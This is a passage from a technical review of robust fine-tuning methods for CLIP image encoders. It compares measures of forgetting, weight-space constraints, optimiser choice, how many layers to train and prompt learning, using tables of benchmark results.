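Suppose CLIP's image vectors have two features, one for lemons and one for photos, and fine-tuning swaps them. CKA stays at 1 because it ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but a text vector of (1, 0) for "lemon" would now match photos instead of lemons. Embedding drift detects the swap, whereas high CKA does not guarantee that CLIP's image vectors still match its text vectors.

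### Predicting what the encoder forgets

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, tested how well these measures predict forgetting. Xia adapted CLIP ViT-B/32 to EuroSAT (land use in satellite images) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds), using full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small additions to frozen weight matrices. Each combination of dataset and method used four learning rates and three random seeds, for 48 runs in total. Xia then repeated the experiment on DTD (textures) and GTSRB (traffic signs) to check the conclusions.

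Xia measured retention, the share of zero-shot accuracy on other tasks that remains after adaptation. Xia combined the adapted image encoder with text vectors for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of animals and objects. Zero-shot CLIP classifies 61.3% of these pictures correctly, so 41.2% retention means an accuracy of about 25%. The table shows the learning rate with the best validation accuracy for each method.

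| Task | Method | Task accuracy (%) | CKA | Retention on CIFAR-100 (%) | Retention on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 97.2 | 0.802 | 41.2 | 73.7 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 95.2 | 0.900 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.3 | 0.676 | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Pets | LoRA | 89.9 | 0.935 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| DTD | Full fine-tuning | 71.8 | 0.743 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| DTD | LoRA | 71.2 | 0.945 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
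| GTSRB | Full fine-tuning | 94.6 | 0.711 | 7.0 | 19.7 |
| GTSRB | LoRA | 80.8 | 0.876 | 67.2 | 95.7 |

LoRA preserved far more in every case, and on three of the four tasks its accuracy was at most two points lower. On traffic signs it was almost 14 points lower. Part of that gap may come from the learning rate. On all four tasks, LoRA did best at the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have worked better.

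On EuroSAT, a linear probe on the frozen encoder caused no forgetting but reached only 85.1% accuracy. Averaging the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones at α = 0.5 raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, with a task accuracy of 94.5%, which is about as good a compromise as LoRA's.

Ranking the 48 runs by CKA gave nearly the same order as ranking them by retention (Spearman correlation 0.96). The correlation was 0.95 on the two held-out tasks. It was also 0.96 when Xia computed CKA after the first of six epochs, using about 200 unlabelled images from the new task, so a user could stop a damaging run early.

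Embedding drift tracked retention nearly as well as CKA did (its correlation was −0.92, negative because more drift means less retention), and the study has too few configurations to show that CKA is better. Among the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, selecting by embedding drift gave a run with 56.9% retention, while selecting by CKA gave one with 50.1%.

Weight distance had a correlation of −0.84, and using it to choose a run led to a worse mistake. On DTD, the chosen run had 23.0% retention when one with 86.2% was available. Retention depends on where the weights change. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the encoder's weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, but it retained 83.8% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning.

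The study used only one family of encoders and fewer than 2,000 training images per task. Retention also differs from OOD accuracy on the same task. An encoder adapted to EuroSAT could lose its ability to classify animals and still classify satellite images from a new region. Xia did not test this. Because the retention test uses CLIP's text vectors, it also counts features as lost when they are still present but no longer aligned with those vectors, as in the swapped example.

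### Penalising distance from the original weights

A simple way to limit drift is to add the squared distance from the pretrained weights to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

This penalty, known as L2-SP, pulls each weight back in proportion to how far it has moved. The evidence for CLIP is mixed. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, L2-SP raised average accuracy on the five ImageNet variants from 54.8% to 57.9% without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, found no benefit on ImageNet and suspected that the penalty conflicted with their training recipe.

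The penalty may also be too uniform across layers. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) argues that a large λ stops every layer from learning the task and a small λ restrains none of them enough.

### A separate limit for each layer

TPGM, the method in the 2023 paper, sets a maximum distance γ for each group of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix. If training moves the weights θ beyond it, a projection brings them back:

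θ̃ = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ)

For example, if a layer has moved a distance of 5 and its limit is 2, the projection keeps 40% of the change. WiSE-FT does the same with α = 0.4, except that here each layer has its own α. TPGM learns the limits by adjusting γ to reduce the loss on validation images from the adaptation domain, while the trained weights stay fixed.

For CLIP's ViT-B, Tian and colleagues applied the projection only once, after fine-tuning. In this form, TPGM is weight averaging with a learned α for each group of weights. The OOD column averages the scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. These scores are lower than in other papers because the model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, even for test sets that contain only 200.

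| Method | ImageNet (%) | Three variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.7 | 44.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.2 | 40.6 |
| L2-SP | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 50.7 |
| TPGM | 84.2 | 48.6 |
| TPGM with tighter limits | 82.4 | 51.4 |

TPGM gained 8 points of accuracy under distribution shift without losing accuracy on ImageNet. With tighter limits, it slightly outperformed WiSE-FT on both measures, so setting a separate limit for each layer seems to help a little. The learned limits were tightest in the layers nearest the input, which probably detect general patterns useful for most tasks.

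TPGM also works when weight averaging fails. Tian and colleagues found that averaging the weights of CLIP's ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning drastically reduced its accuracy, so they applied TPGM's projection at every training step. After training on DomainNet photographs, the model scored 83.6% on photographs and 39.7% on the other styles, compared with 80.9% and 34.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. With a tenth of the photographs, TPGM scored 30.4% on the other styles, compared with 19.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

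They also derived an upper bound on the expected error of a linear model that keeps a fraction α of its change:

error ≤ (1 − α)·ε·τ + (ε + α·‖θ − θ₀‖)·τ⊥

Here ε is the distance from the pretrained weights to the ideal ones, and τ and τ⊥ are the average sizes of the parts of a test input that lie inside and outside the directions covered by the training data. Good pretrained weights (small ε) and unfamiliar inputs (large τ⊥) both favour a small α. But the bound is linear in α, so it is either flat or lowest at α = 0 or α = 1. It cannot explain why intermediate values work best in practice.

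### Restraining a layer only when it turns back

SPD (selective projection decay), from the 2024 paper, does without learned limits. At each step t, it computes for every layer

cₜ = −gₜᵀ(θₜ₋₁ − θ₀)

where gₜ is the gradient of the task loss. If cₜ is positive, moving further from the pretrained weights would still reduce the loss, and SPD leaves the layer alone. If cₜ is negative, the loss would fall if the layer moved back, but the optimiser's momentum may still carry it outwards. SPD then pulls the layer back:

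θₜ = θ̃ₜ − λ·rₜ·(θ̃ₜ − θ₀), with rₜ = max(0, dₜ − dₜ₋₁)/dₜ

θ̃ₜ is the layer after the ordinary update, dₜ its distance from θ₀, and dₜ₋₁ its distance before the update. Suppose the update moved the layer from a distance of 2.0 to 2.5. Then rₜ = 0.2, and with λ = 1 SPD undoes 20% of the layer's total movement, which puts it back at 2.0. The method has one setting to tune, λ, and requires a copy of the pretrained weights in memory.

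### Reusing the contrastive loss

*Finetune like you pretrain* (FLYP) keeps CLIP's contrastive loss instead of explicitly limiting distance from the pretrained model. It updates both encoders, using captions made from the labels.

For ViT-B/16, FLYP scored 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.2% on the five variants, compared with 81.4% and 54.8% for standard fine-tuning. LP-FT scored about the same as FLYP on the variants (60.5%), and FLYP was clearly ahead of it only after weight averaging (63.2% against 61.8%).

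The paper's further experiments help separate the effects of the loss and the text-based head, and show that both matter. Updating both encoders with the usual classification loss, using the text vectors as the head, gave much lower ImageNet accuracy than FLYP. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder also lowered accuracy.

Removing false mismatches from the contrastive loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and the reason is still unclear. In a batch of 256 tissue images with two classes, about half of the captions are correct for any given image, but the loss treats all except one as wrong, so removing these false mismatches should have helped.

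### Keeping changes within a dictionary of features

The methods so far restrain the weights or change the loss. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, restrain the encoder's output instead. Their method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector r as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

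s = TopK(W_e·r), r ≈ W_d·s

The matrix W_e turns the features into scores for the dictionary entries, and TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_d are the dictionary entries. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 entries, and each image uses 16 of them. Morelli and colleagues trained the dictionary on zero-shot CLIP's features for the task's training images, without labels, and then froze it.

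SAE-FT adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss. The first, ‖Δr − W_d·Δs‖², penalises any change in an image's features (Δr) that the dictionary W_d cannot express through changes in the image's dictionary scores (Δs). The second penalises the use of entries that the image did not use before fine-tuning. Training can still strengthen or weaken the entries already in use. In one example, zero-shot CLIP labelled a pirate ship a schooner, and the most active entry was for schooners. After SAE-FT, the most active entry was for pirate ships, and the schooner entry stayed active but weaker.

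The team compared SAE-FT with a plain penalty on the change in features, λ‖Δr‖². They computed CKA on the encoder's final output for ImageNet test images, whereas Xia averaged CKA over all 12 blocks, so the two sets of values are not comparable. In the table, the variants are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch. The other datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10. The models classified images from these four datasets using text vectors, without further training.

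| Method (ViT-B/16) | CKA with zero-shot CLIP | Share of dictionary entries kept | ImageNet (%) | Four variants (%) | Four other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 86.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 81.3 | 59.1 | 83.1 |
| FLYP | not reported | not reported | 82.6 | 60.6 | 85.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.43 | 81.7 | 64.4 | 86.5 |
| Plain feature penalty | 1.00 | 0.67 | 82.8 | 64.5 | 87.8 |
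| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 82.9 | 64.6 | 87.8 |

Limiting feature drift works, but almost all of the benefit comes from the plain penalty. SAE-FT's lead of 0.1 points under shift is no larger than the standard deviation across its runs. The dictionary may matter more when zero-shot CLIP is weak. On images from new wildlife cameras in iWildCam, SAE-FT had a macro F1 of 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty and 35.6 for full fine-tuning, though SAE-FT's standard deviation was 1.6. On FMoW's satellite images, SAE-FT and the plain penalty tied.

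The dictionary also lets researchers see which concepts changed, but it needs careful tuning. Using 32 entries per image instead of 16, without retuning the penalties, cut accuracy on ImageNet-R from 78.5% to 72.0%.

The iWildCam results add evidence on the earlier disagreement about averaging when zero-shot CLIP is weak. With ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 lowered macro F1 on new cameras from 35.6 to 30.8, and even the best α gave only 33.1. Wortsman and colleagues had found a gain with a larger encoder.

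CKA is a poor guide to OOD accuracy among these methods. WiSE-FT drifted much further than SAE-FT but scored almost the same on the variants. A linear probe has a CKA of 1, since its encoder never changes, yet the probe in *Finetune like you pretrain* averaged only 58.5% on the same four variants. CKA measures only the encoder, so it doesn't reflect any damage done by the head. The plain feature penalty keeps the encoder almost unchanged and scores 6 points higher than the probe. This fits the earlier example with imperfect features, where letting the encoder change did less harm than retraining only the head.

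### Comparing the methods on one encoder

*The Geometry of Robustness* compares most of these methods on ViT-B/32 after training on ImageNet. Its OOD average is roughly the mean of two different scores. One is accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. The other is accuracy on eight other datasets, including cars, flowers and textures, which measures how much of its ability to do other tasks the model has kept.

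| Method (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet (%) | Three variants (%) | Eight other datasets (%) | Reported OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.35 | 55.58 | 59.31 | 57.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.86 | 55.98 | 57.21 | 56.59 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20 | 56.06 | 60.40 | 58.05 |
| FLYP | 72.15 | 56.27 | 54.37 | 55.32 |
| TPGM | 74.13 | 56.90 | 58.23 | 57.56 |
| SPD | 73.68 | 56.59 | 58.01 | 57.53 |

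FLYP has the lowest OOD average here, although it clearly beat full fine-tuning in its own paper. Most of this discrepancy comes from the eight other datasets, which that paper did not include in its OOD score. On the three ImageNet variants, FLYP is slightly ahead of both full fine-tuning and WiSE-FT. Its worst result is on car models, where accuracy falls from 51.5% to 33.7%, compared with 45.4% after full fine-tuning. This is probably because FLYP also trains the text encoder, so training on ImageNet captions can shift the text vectors for car models, which ordinary fine-tuning does not change.

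The choice of variants also affects the average, which leaves out ImageNet-A, where FLYP scores 30.1% and full fine-tuning scores 22.5%. The batch size may have lowered FLYP's result a little further. The comparison lists a batch size of 256, and in FLYP's own paper, using 256 instead of 512 on ImageNet lowered OOD accuracy by about one point.

In the same comparison with ViT-B/16, FLYP scores 67.3% and full fine-tuning 66.0%. This is weak confirmation, because FLYP's scores on ImageNet and its variants match those in its own paper to the decimal and may have been taken from it. Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet raised accuracy on the eight other datasets from 64.9% to 71.5%, whereas fine-tuning ViT-B/32 lowered it.

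The WiSE-FT result probably reflects a low α. *The Geometry of Robustness* reports a relative weight distance of 0.38 for full fine-tuning and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. Averaging multiplies the distance by α, so if both figures come from the same fine-tuned model, α was about 0.2. This would explain why WiSE-FT kept so much accuracy on other datasets but scored 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues found no such loss with their encoders at α = 0.5.

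TPGM and SPD have the best balance in the ViT-B/32 table, with ImageNet accuracy within about a point of full fine-tuning and an OOD average slightly above zero-shot CLIP's. But their lead under shift is small. All five fine-tuned models are within one point of each other on the three variants, and the table doesn't show variation between runs. The comparison also comes from the group that developed both methods.

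## How much of the damage comes from the training settings

Full fine-tuning may damage CLIP's encoder because the updates are too large, rather than because they change all its weights, as the case for freezing assumes. The learning rate scales every update, and a high rate can move the encoder far from its pretrained state within a few steps. If that is the main cause, full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate could be almost as safe as freezing while still letting the encoder learn.

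Wortsman and colleagues varied the settings of full fine-tuning on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16. Training for ten epochs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. In their main comparison, full fine-tuning lowered this encoder's accuracy under shift by 4.3 points, so the learning rate alone could determine whether fine-tuning helps or harms accuracy on new domains.

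Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 8 points under distribution shift. Choosing between two such runs by their ImageNet validation accuracy is therefore unreliable, and can lead to picking the one that is less robust to shift.

### SGD and Adam with a few images per class

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, attribute the poor results of fully fine-tuning CLIP on a few labelled images to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Many other papers treat full fine-tuning as hopeless in this setting on the grounds that a model with so many trainable weights should overfit. Mrabah and colleagues fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, satellite images, car models and textures, with 1 to 16 images per class. Every run lasted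 30 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

The table compares two common optimisers by percentage accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Adam also rescales each change using that weight's gradients so far.

| Encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | SGD, 1 image per class | SGD, 16 images | Adam, 1 image per class | Adam, 16 images |
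|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.2 | 67.7 | 79.1 | 8.8 | 35.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.1 | 72.8 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 31.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 18.1 | 48.1 |

With SGD, even one image per class improved on zero-shot CLIP by at least 7 points, whereas Adam left every encoder far below zero-shot accuracy even with 16 images per class. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, did the same.

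Full fine-tuning with SGD also averaged higher than the parameter-efficient methods in the study, though some margins were small. With ViT-B/32 and two images per class, it scored 70.6%, compared with 68.3% for LoRA. With four images, it scored 73.2%, compared with 72.3% for PiSSA, a variant of LoRA.

All of these results are ID, since each model was tested on images from the dataset it had trained on. The 11 datasets include ImageNet but not its shifted variants. The study shows that full fine-tuning can learn from very few images without ruining the encoder for that task, but it did not test whether SGD preserves accuracy on other domains.

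### How Adam scales its steps

For a weight θ with gradient gₜ at step t, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

It then updates the weight:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero. The average of squares, vₜ, is called the second moment. Dividing by its square root gives relatively larger steps to weights whose gradients are usually small.

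On the first step, m̂ is the gradient and v̂ is its square, so the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and every weight moves by about η. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001, and η is 10⁻⁴. SGD moves them by 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, while Adam moves both by about 10⁻⁴.

Mrabah and colleagues argue that a few images give Adam a bad estimate of the second moment. Many weights that matter for the whole task may get almost no gradient from ten images. Adam then divides their gradients by too small a number, which turns weak, unreliable gradients into full-sized steps. As the model fits the images, the gradients and the second moment both shrink. In one-shot tests on three datasets, the second moment was smaller than the one computed from the full training set for both encoders, and the resulting update was about three times too long.

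But a factor of three is small compared with the difference between the two optimisers. On those three datasets, Adam's first step was 82, 126 and 213 times as large as SGD's. A follow-up on six datasets weakens the explanation further. With the same batch size for the few images and the full training set, the second moment was no longer too small on average, even with one image per class. Adam's update was 1.65 times too long with one image per class and 1.03 times too long with 16. But Adam's first step was still about 140 to 150 times as large as SGD's at every number of images, and accuracy still collapsed with 16 images per class.

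Adam's divisors for individual weights were still inaccurate in the follow-up, so scarce data may do some harm. But most of the difference in step size is probably because Adam takes much larger steps than SGD at the same learning rate.

### Giving Adam smaller steps

To test the effect of step size directly, the team lowered Adam's learning rate so that its first step was the same size as SGD's, then kept that rate for the rest of training. They left the rest of Adam unchanged, including its use of the second moment. Across six datasets and 1 to 16 images per class, Adam's mean accuracy rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. The same correction on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, raised accuracy from 38.9% to 76.6%, compared with 76.3% for SGD.

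One objection to the original comparison is that it used the same learning rate for both optimisers, which suited SGD but not Adam. Mrabah and colleagues ran controls with lower rates and with warmup, which raises the rate gradually at the start of training, and the results support the objection. The table averages runs on the same six datasets with 1, 4 and 16 images per class.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Accuracy (%) |
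|---|---|
| SGD, 10⁻⁴ | 74.6 |
| Adam, 10⁻⁴ | 15.0 |
| Adam, 10⁻⁵ | 68.4 |
| Adam, 10⁻⁶ | 76.1 |
| Adam, 10⁻⁷ | 69.3 |
| Adam, 10⁻⁴ after warmup, then held constant | 74.4 |
| Adam, 10⁻⁴ after warmup, then gradually lowered | 76.3 |

Adam's best learning rate is a hundredth of the shared one, roughly as expected from the difference in first steps. In the warmup runs shown, the learning rate increased gradually over only the first 5% of updates. A run with one satellite image for each of ten classes has 30 updates, so the warmup covers one or two of them. Much of the damage must therefore happen at the very start.

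SGD also fails when its steps are large. In one-shot runs on a different six datasets, its accuracy after 30 epochs was 78.8% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 61.6% at 10⁻³ and 4.2% at 10⁻². The paper's results therefore support using small steps much more strongly than they support choosing SGD over Adam.

Even a low learning rate can reduce accuracy over a long training run. In the same one-shot runs, accuracy fell from 79.7% after 30 epochs to 73.3% after 300 with Adam at 10⁻⁶, and from 78.8% to 74.0% with SGD at 10⁻⁴. With SGD at 10⁻⁵, it held steady, at 79.7% after 30 epochs and 80.1% after 300.

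### How many blocks to train

In *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested it on shifted data. They varied how many of the image encoder's 12 transformer blocks they updated, counting from the output end. They started from the text-based head, gave it a higher learning rate than the encoder, and chose settings and checkpoints by in-distribution (ID) validation accuracy.

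They also repeated the experiment with the contrastive loss, updating blocks in both encoders, much as *Finetune like you pretrain* did on the full dataset. The OOD columns in the table show the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch.

| Part trained | Image encoder only, ID (%) | Image encoder only, OOD (%) | Both encoders, ID (%) | Both encoders, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
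| None (zero-shot CLIP) | 66.75 | 57.15 | 66.75 | 57.15 |
| Linear layer | 73.88 | 60.01 | 72.12 | 59.50 |
| Top two blocks | 75.06 | 61.28 | 73.62 | 61.29 |
| Top four blocks | 74.29 | 61.21 | 73.61 | 61.33 |
| Top seven blocks | 73.23 | 61.44 | 74.41 | 59.31 |
| All 12 blocks | 72.81 | 61.29 | 74.33 | 58.24 |

When Wang and colleagues trained only the image encoder, updating all 12 blocks did no more harm under distribution shift than updating four. Every version beat zero-shot CLIP on the variants, and training any number of blocks beat training only the linear layer. On in-distribution data, however, updating every block gave accuracy 1.5 points lower than updating four and more than 2 points lower than updating two. They recommend training the top four blocks, but training two did at least as well in these results.

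Full fine-tuning looks worse when both encoders are trained. OOD accuracy fell from 61.3% when four blocks were trained to 58.2% when all of them were, while ID accuracy rose slightly. The extra damage may come from changes to the text encoder, but the training loss also differs, so the two effects can't be separated in this comparison.

The training images mattered more than the number of image-encoder blocks trained. Wang and colleagues searched LAION's captions for the class names and added the matching images to the training data. With the top four blocks trained, this raised OOD accuracy from 61.2% to 63.5% and lowered ID accuracy from 74.3% to 73.5%.

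### Small weight changes on many tasks

Few-shot results depend heavily on which images a researcher draws, and few-shot users rarely have enough labels to tune the learning rate. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around both problems. It draws 600 small tasks from each of ten datasets, with 2 to 15 classes per task for most datasets and at most ten training images per class. For each task, they train models with a range of learning rates and numbers of epochs, then average the models' class scores, so a method that works at only one setting scores poorly.

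The best learning rate varied even within one dataset. Across ten one-shot tasks drawn from the same satellite images, it ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the encoder of DINOv2, an image-only model. The team used Adam, and all these rates are below the 10⁻⁴ at which Mrabah and colleagues saw training with Adam collapse.

Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning both of CLIP's encoders averaged 82.7%, compared with 69.1% for zero-shot CLIP and at most 81.5% for the prompt methods they tested. They also tested the adapted models on classes absent from training, where fine-tuning scored 71.3% and zero-shot CLIP 69.3%. These classes came from the same datasets, so the test measures how well the models retain other knowledge, not how robust they are to a new domain. Luo and colleagues leave OOD generalisation to future work.

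They then measured the distance between the original and the adapted weights in each transformer block. It was 0.01 to 0.07 after full fine-tuning and 0.4 to 1.0 after LoRA. They suggest that full fine-tuning avoids overfitting because it spreads tiny changes over all the weights and stays close to the pretrained model. But in their own paired test, LoRA scored about one point higher on average despite moving the weights much further, which does not fit that explanation well.

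Small weight changes also don't guarantee small feature changes. In the last few layers, features changed more under full fine-tuning than under LoRA, even though the weights changed less. This fits Xia's finding that weight distance is a poor guide to what an encoder forgets.

Mrabah and colleagues also found that the weights barely changed, with a relative distance of only 0.007% to 0.013% after one-shot training with SGD on three datasets. The distance was 38% after full fine-tuning on ImageNet in *The Geometry of Robustness*. A model can still overfit when its weights change this little. On textures, loss on the full training set was lowest after ten epochs and then rose, while loss on the few training images kept falling.

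### Why full datasets give different results

The few-shot results seem to contradict the large OOD losses in earlier sections. The closest comparison is with Nam and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same encoder on the full ImageNet training set, starting from the same kind of head and testing on the same four variants. Relative to zero-shot CLIP, their model gained 14.6 points on ImageNet and lost 2.2 on the variants. Wang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model, trained on 16 images per class, gained 6.1 points on ImageNet and 4.1 on the variants. Neither the head nor the size of the distribution shift can explain why accuracy on the variants fell in one study and rose in the other.

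The amount of training is a more likely reason. ImageNet has about 80 times as many images as the 16-shot version, and Wortsman and colleagues' runs took about 25,000 steps. Adam moves a weight by up to roughly the learning rate at each step. Their learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and declined over training, so 25,000 steps could move a weight by up to about 0.4, compared with 0.00003 for 30 steps at 10⁻⁶.

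How far the weights move explains only part of the damage, because Adam's one-shot runs failed even though they were short. Thirty steps at 10⁻⁴ could move a weight by only 0.003, yet accuracy collapsed. One large first step based on ten images changes many weights at once, and the same ten images provide little information for repairing the damage. Training on a million photographs can correct such mistakes in later steps, but mainly for photographs. This would explain why a high learning rate on a full dataset can leave ID accuracy intact while OOD accuracy falls.

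It would also explain why ID validation works better with few images. In that case, too much training soon lowers accuracy on new images from the same source, so a validation set can catch it. On full ImageNet, the safer and the more damaging run looked almost identical on ID validation. With plenty of data, it is therefore better to default to the lowest learning rate among runs within a fraction of a point of the best validation accuracy than to simply take the top run.

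A bad starting classification head can add to the damage, as it probably did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. All three few-shot studies avoided this by building the head from class names. Wortsman and colleagues also built theirs from class names when training on the full dataset, but their fine-tuned models still lost accuracy under distribution shift.

The few-shot results don't show what happens under a large shift. Two of the three studies tested only on images from the datasets they trained on. Wang and colleagues also tested on other datasets, but only variants of ImageNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong. None of the three studies tested low learning rates on images from new wildlife cameras or hospitals. On such tasks the encoder may need to change a lot, and a learning rate low enough to protect it could also stop it from learning.

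## Training prompts, adapters or small updates

The damage parameter-efficient fine-tuning can do depends on where the trained weights are. A text prompt affects only the class vectors. An adapter after the image encoder changes the image vector just before classification, and the original vector can still be mixed back in. LoRA changes the features inside the encoder, so they can drift from the pretrained ones.

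The table gives the number of parameters trained when adapting ViT-B/16 to ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 16 images per class. The model's image and text vectors have 512 entries. LoRA's number depends on its settings, and the table shows a typical value.

| Method | What training changes | Trained values | Encoder's image vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | four vectors in the text prompt | 2,048 | unchanged |
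| CoCoOp | the same, plus a small network that adjusts them for each image | 34,816 | unchanged |
| CLIP-Adapter | two layers after the image encoder | 131,072 | unchanged, but adjusted before classification |
| Linear probe | the classifier matrix | 512,000 | unchanged |
| Tip-Adapter | nothing, but it stores 8.2 million values | 0 | unchanged |
| Tip-Adapter-F | the stored values | 8.2 million | unchanged |
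| LoRA | low-rank matrices inside the encoder | 8.7 million | changed |
| Full fine-tuning | the whole image encoder | 86 million | changed |

### Learned text prompts

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced CoOp to avoid choosing prompts by trial and error. The prompt for class i is

tᵢ = [v₁, v₂, …, v_M, cᵢ]

where cᵢ holds the word vectors of the class name and v₁ to v_M are trained vectors that all classes share. The frozen text encoder g turns each prompt into a class vector, and the probability of class i for an image with vector f is

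p(i) = exp(cos(g(tᵢ), f)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(g(tⱼ), f)/τ)

CoOp's training sends the gradient back through the text encoder but updates only the M shared vectors. Each class vector must therefore be one that the text encoder can produce from the class name and the shared vectors, whereas a linear probe can put it anywhere. This restriction probably explains much of CoOp's robustness.

CoCoOp, from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, adds a small network h that computes one extra vector from the image and adds it to every prompt vector:

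vₘ(f) = vₘ + h(f)

The class vectors therefore differ from image to image, while the image vector stays the same. The table shows percentage accuracy for ViT-B/16 after training on 16 images per ImageNet class. The second row is a stronger zero-shot baseline, which probably averages many handwritten prompts, from *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024).

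| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one prompt | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 74.0 |
| Zero-shot, stronger baseline | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 50.1 | 77.6 |
| Linear probe | 65.9 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| CoOp | 71.5 | 64.2 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 75.2 |
| CoCoOp | 71.0 | 64.1 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 76.2 |

Zhou and colleagues compared both methods with the single handwritten prompt, and both beat it on every variant. Against the stronger baseline, CoOp gains only on ImageNet-V2 and loses 2.4 points on ImageNet-R. Much of its apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from replacing a mediocre prompt.

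A learned prompt can also overfit the source domain. With CLIP's ResNet-50 and 16 trained vectors, CoOp raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.2% to 63.0% but lowered it on ImageNet Sketch (from 33.3% to 32.7%) and ImageNet-R (from 56.0% to 55.0%). With four vectors, CoOp raised accuracy on both of those datasets.

### Classes absent from training

The damage is much larger when the class names change. In the 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each of 11 datasets in half, trained on 16 images per class from the first half, and tested on each half separately. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over all 11 datasets and for DTD, the texture dataset.

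| Method | Trained classes, average | Other classes, average | Trained classes, DTD | Other classes, DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3 | 74.2 | 53.2 | 59.9 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 79.4 | 41.2 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 56.0 |

On classes it was not trained on, CoOp scored 11 points lower than the zero-shot prompts, even though both encoders stayed frozen. All classes share the trained prompt vectors, so a change that separates the training classes also moves the text embeddings of every other class, and the loss does not keep those embeddings apart. The zero-shot prompts had an advantage, because OpenAI had tuned them using all the classes.

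CoCoOp recovered most of the loss but still scored below zero-shot CLIP on seven of the 11 datasets. Its extra parameters don't explain the improvement. Giving CoOp 60 vectors makes it almost as large as CoCoOp, but lowered its accuracy on the other half of ImageNet's classes from 67.9% to 65.3%. CoCoOp scored 70.4%. CoCoOp is slower than CoOp because it computes new class vectors for each image, so the text encoder must process every class prompt again. Zhou and colleagues could train it on only one image at a time.

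### A residual path around the adapter

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, left the prompts alone and trained two layers on the image encoder's output:

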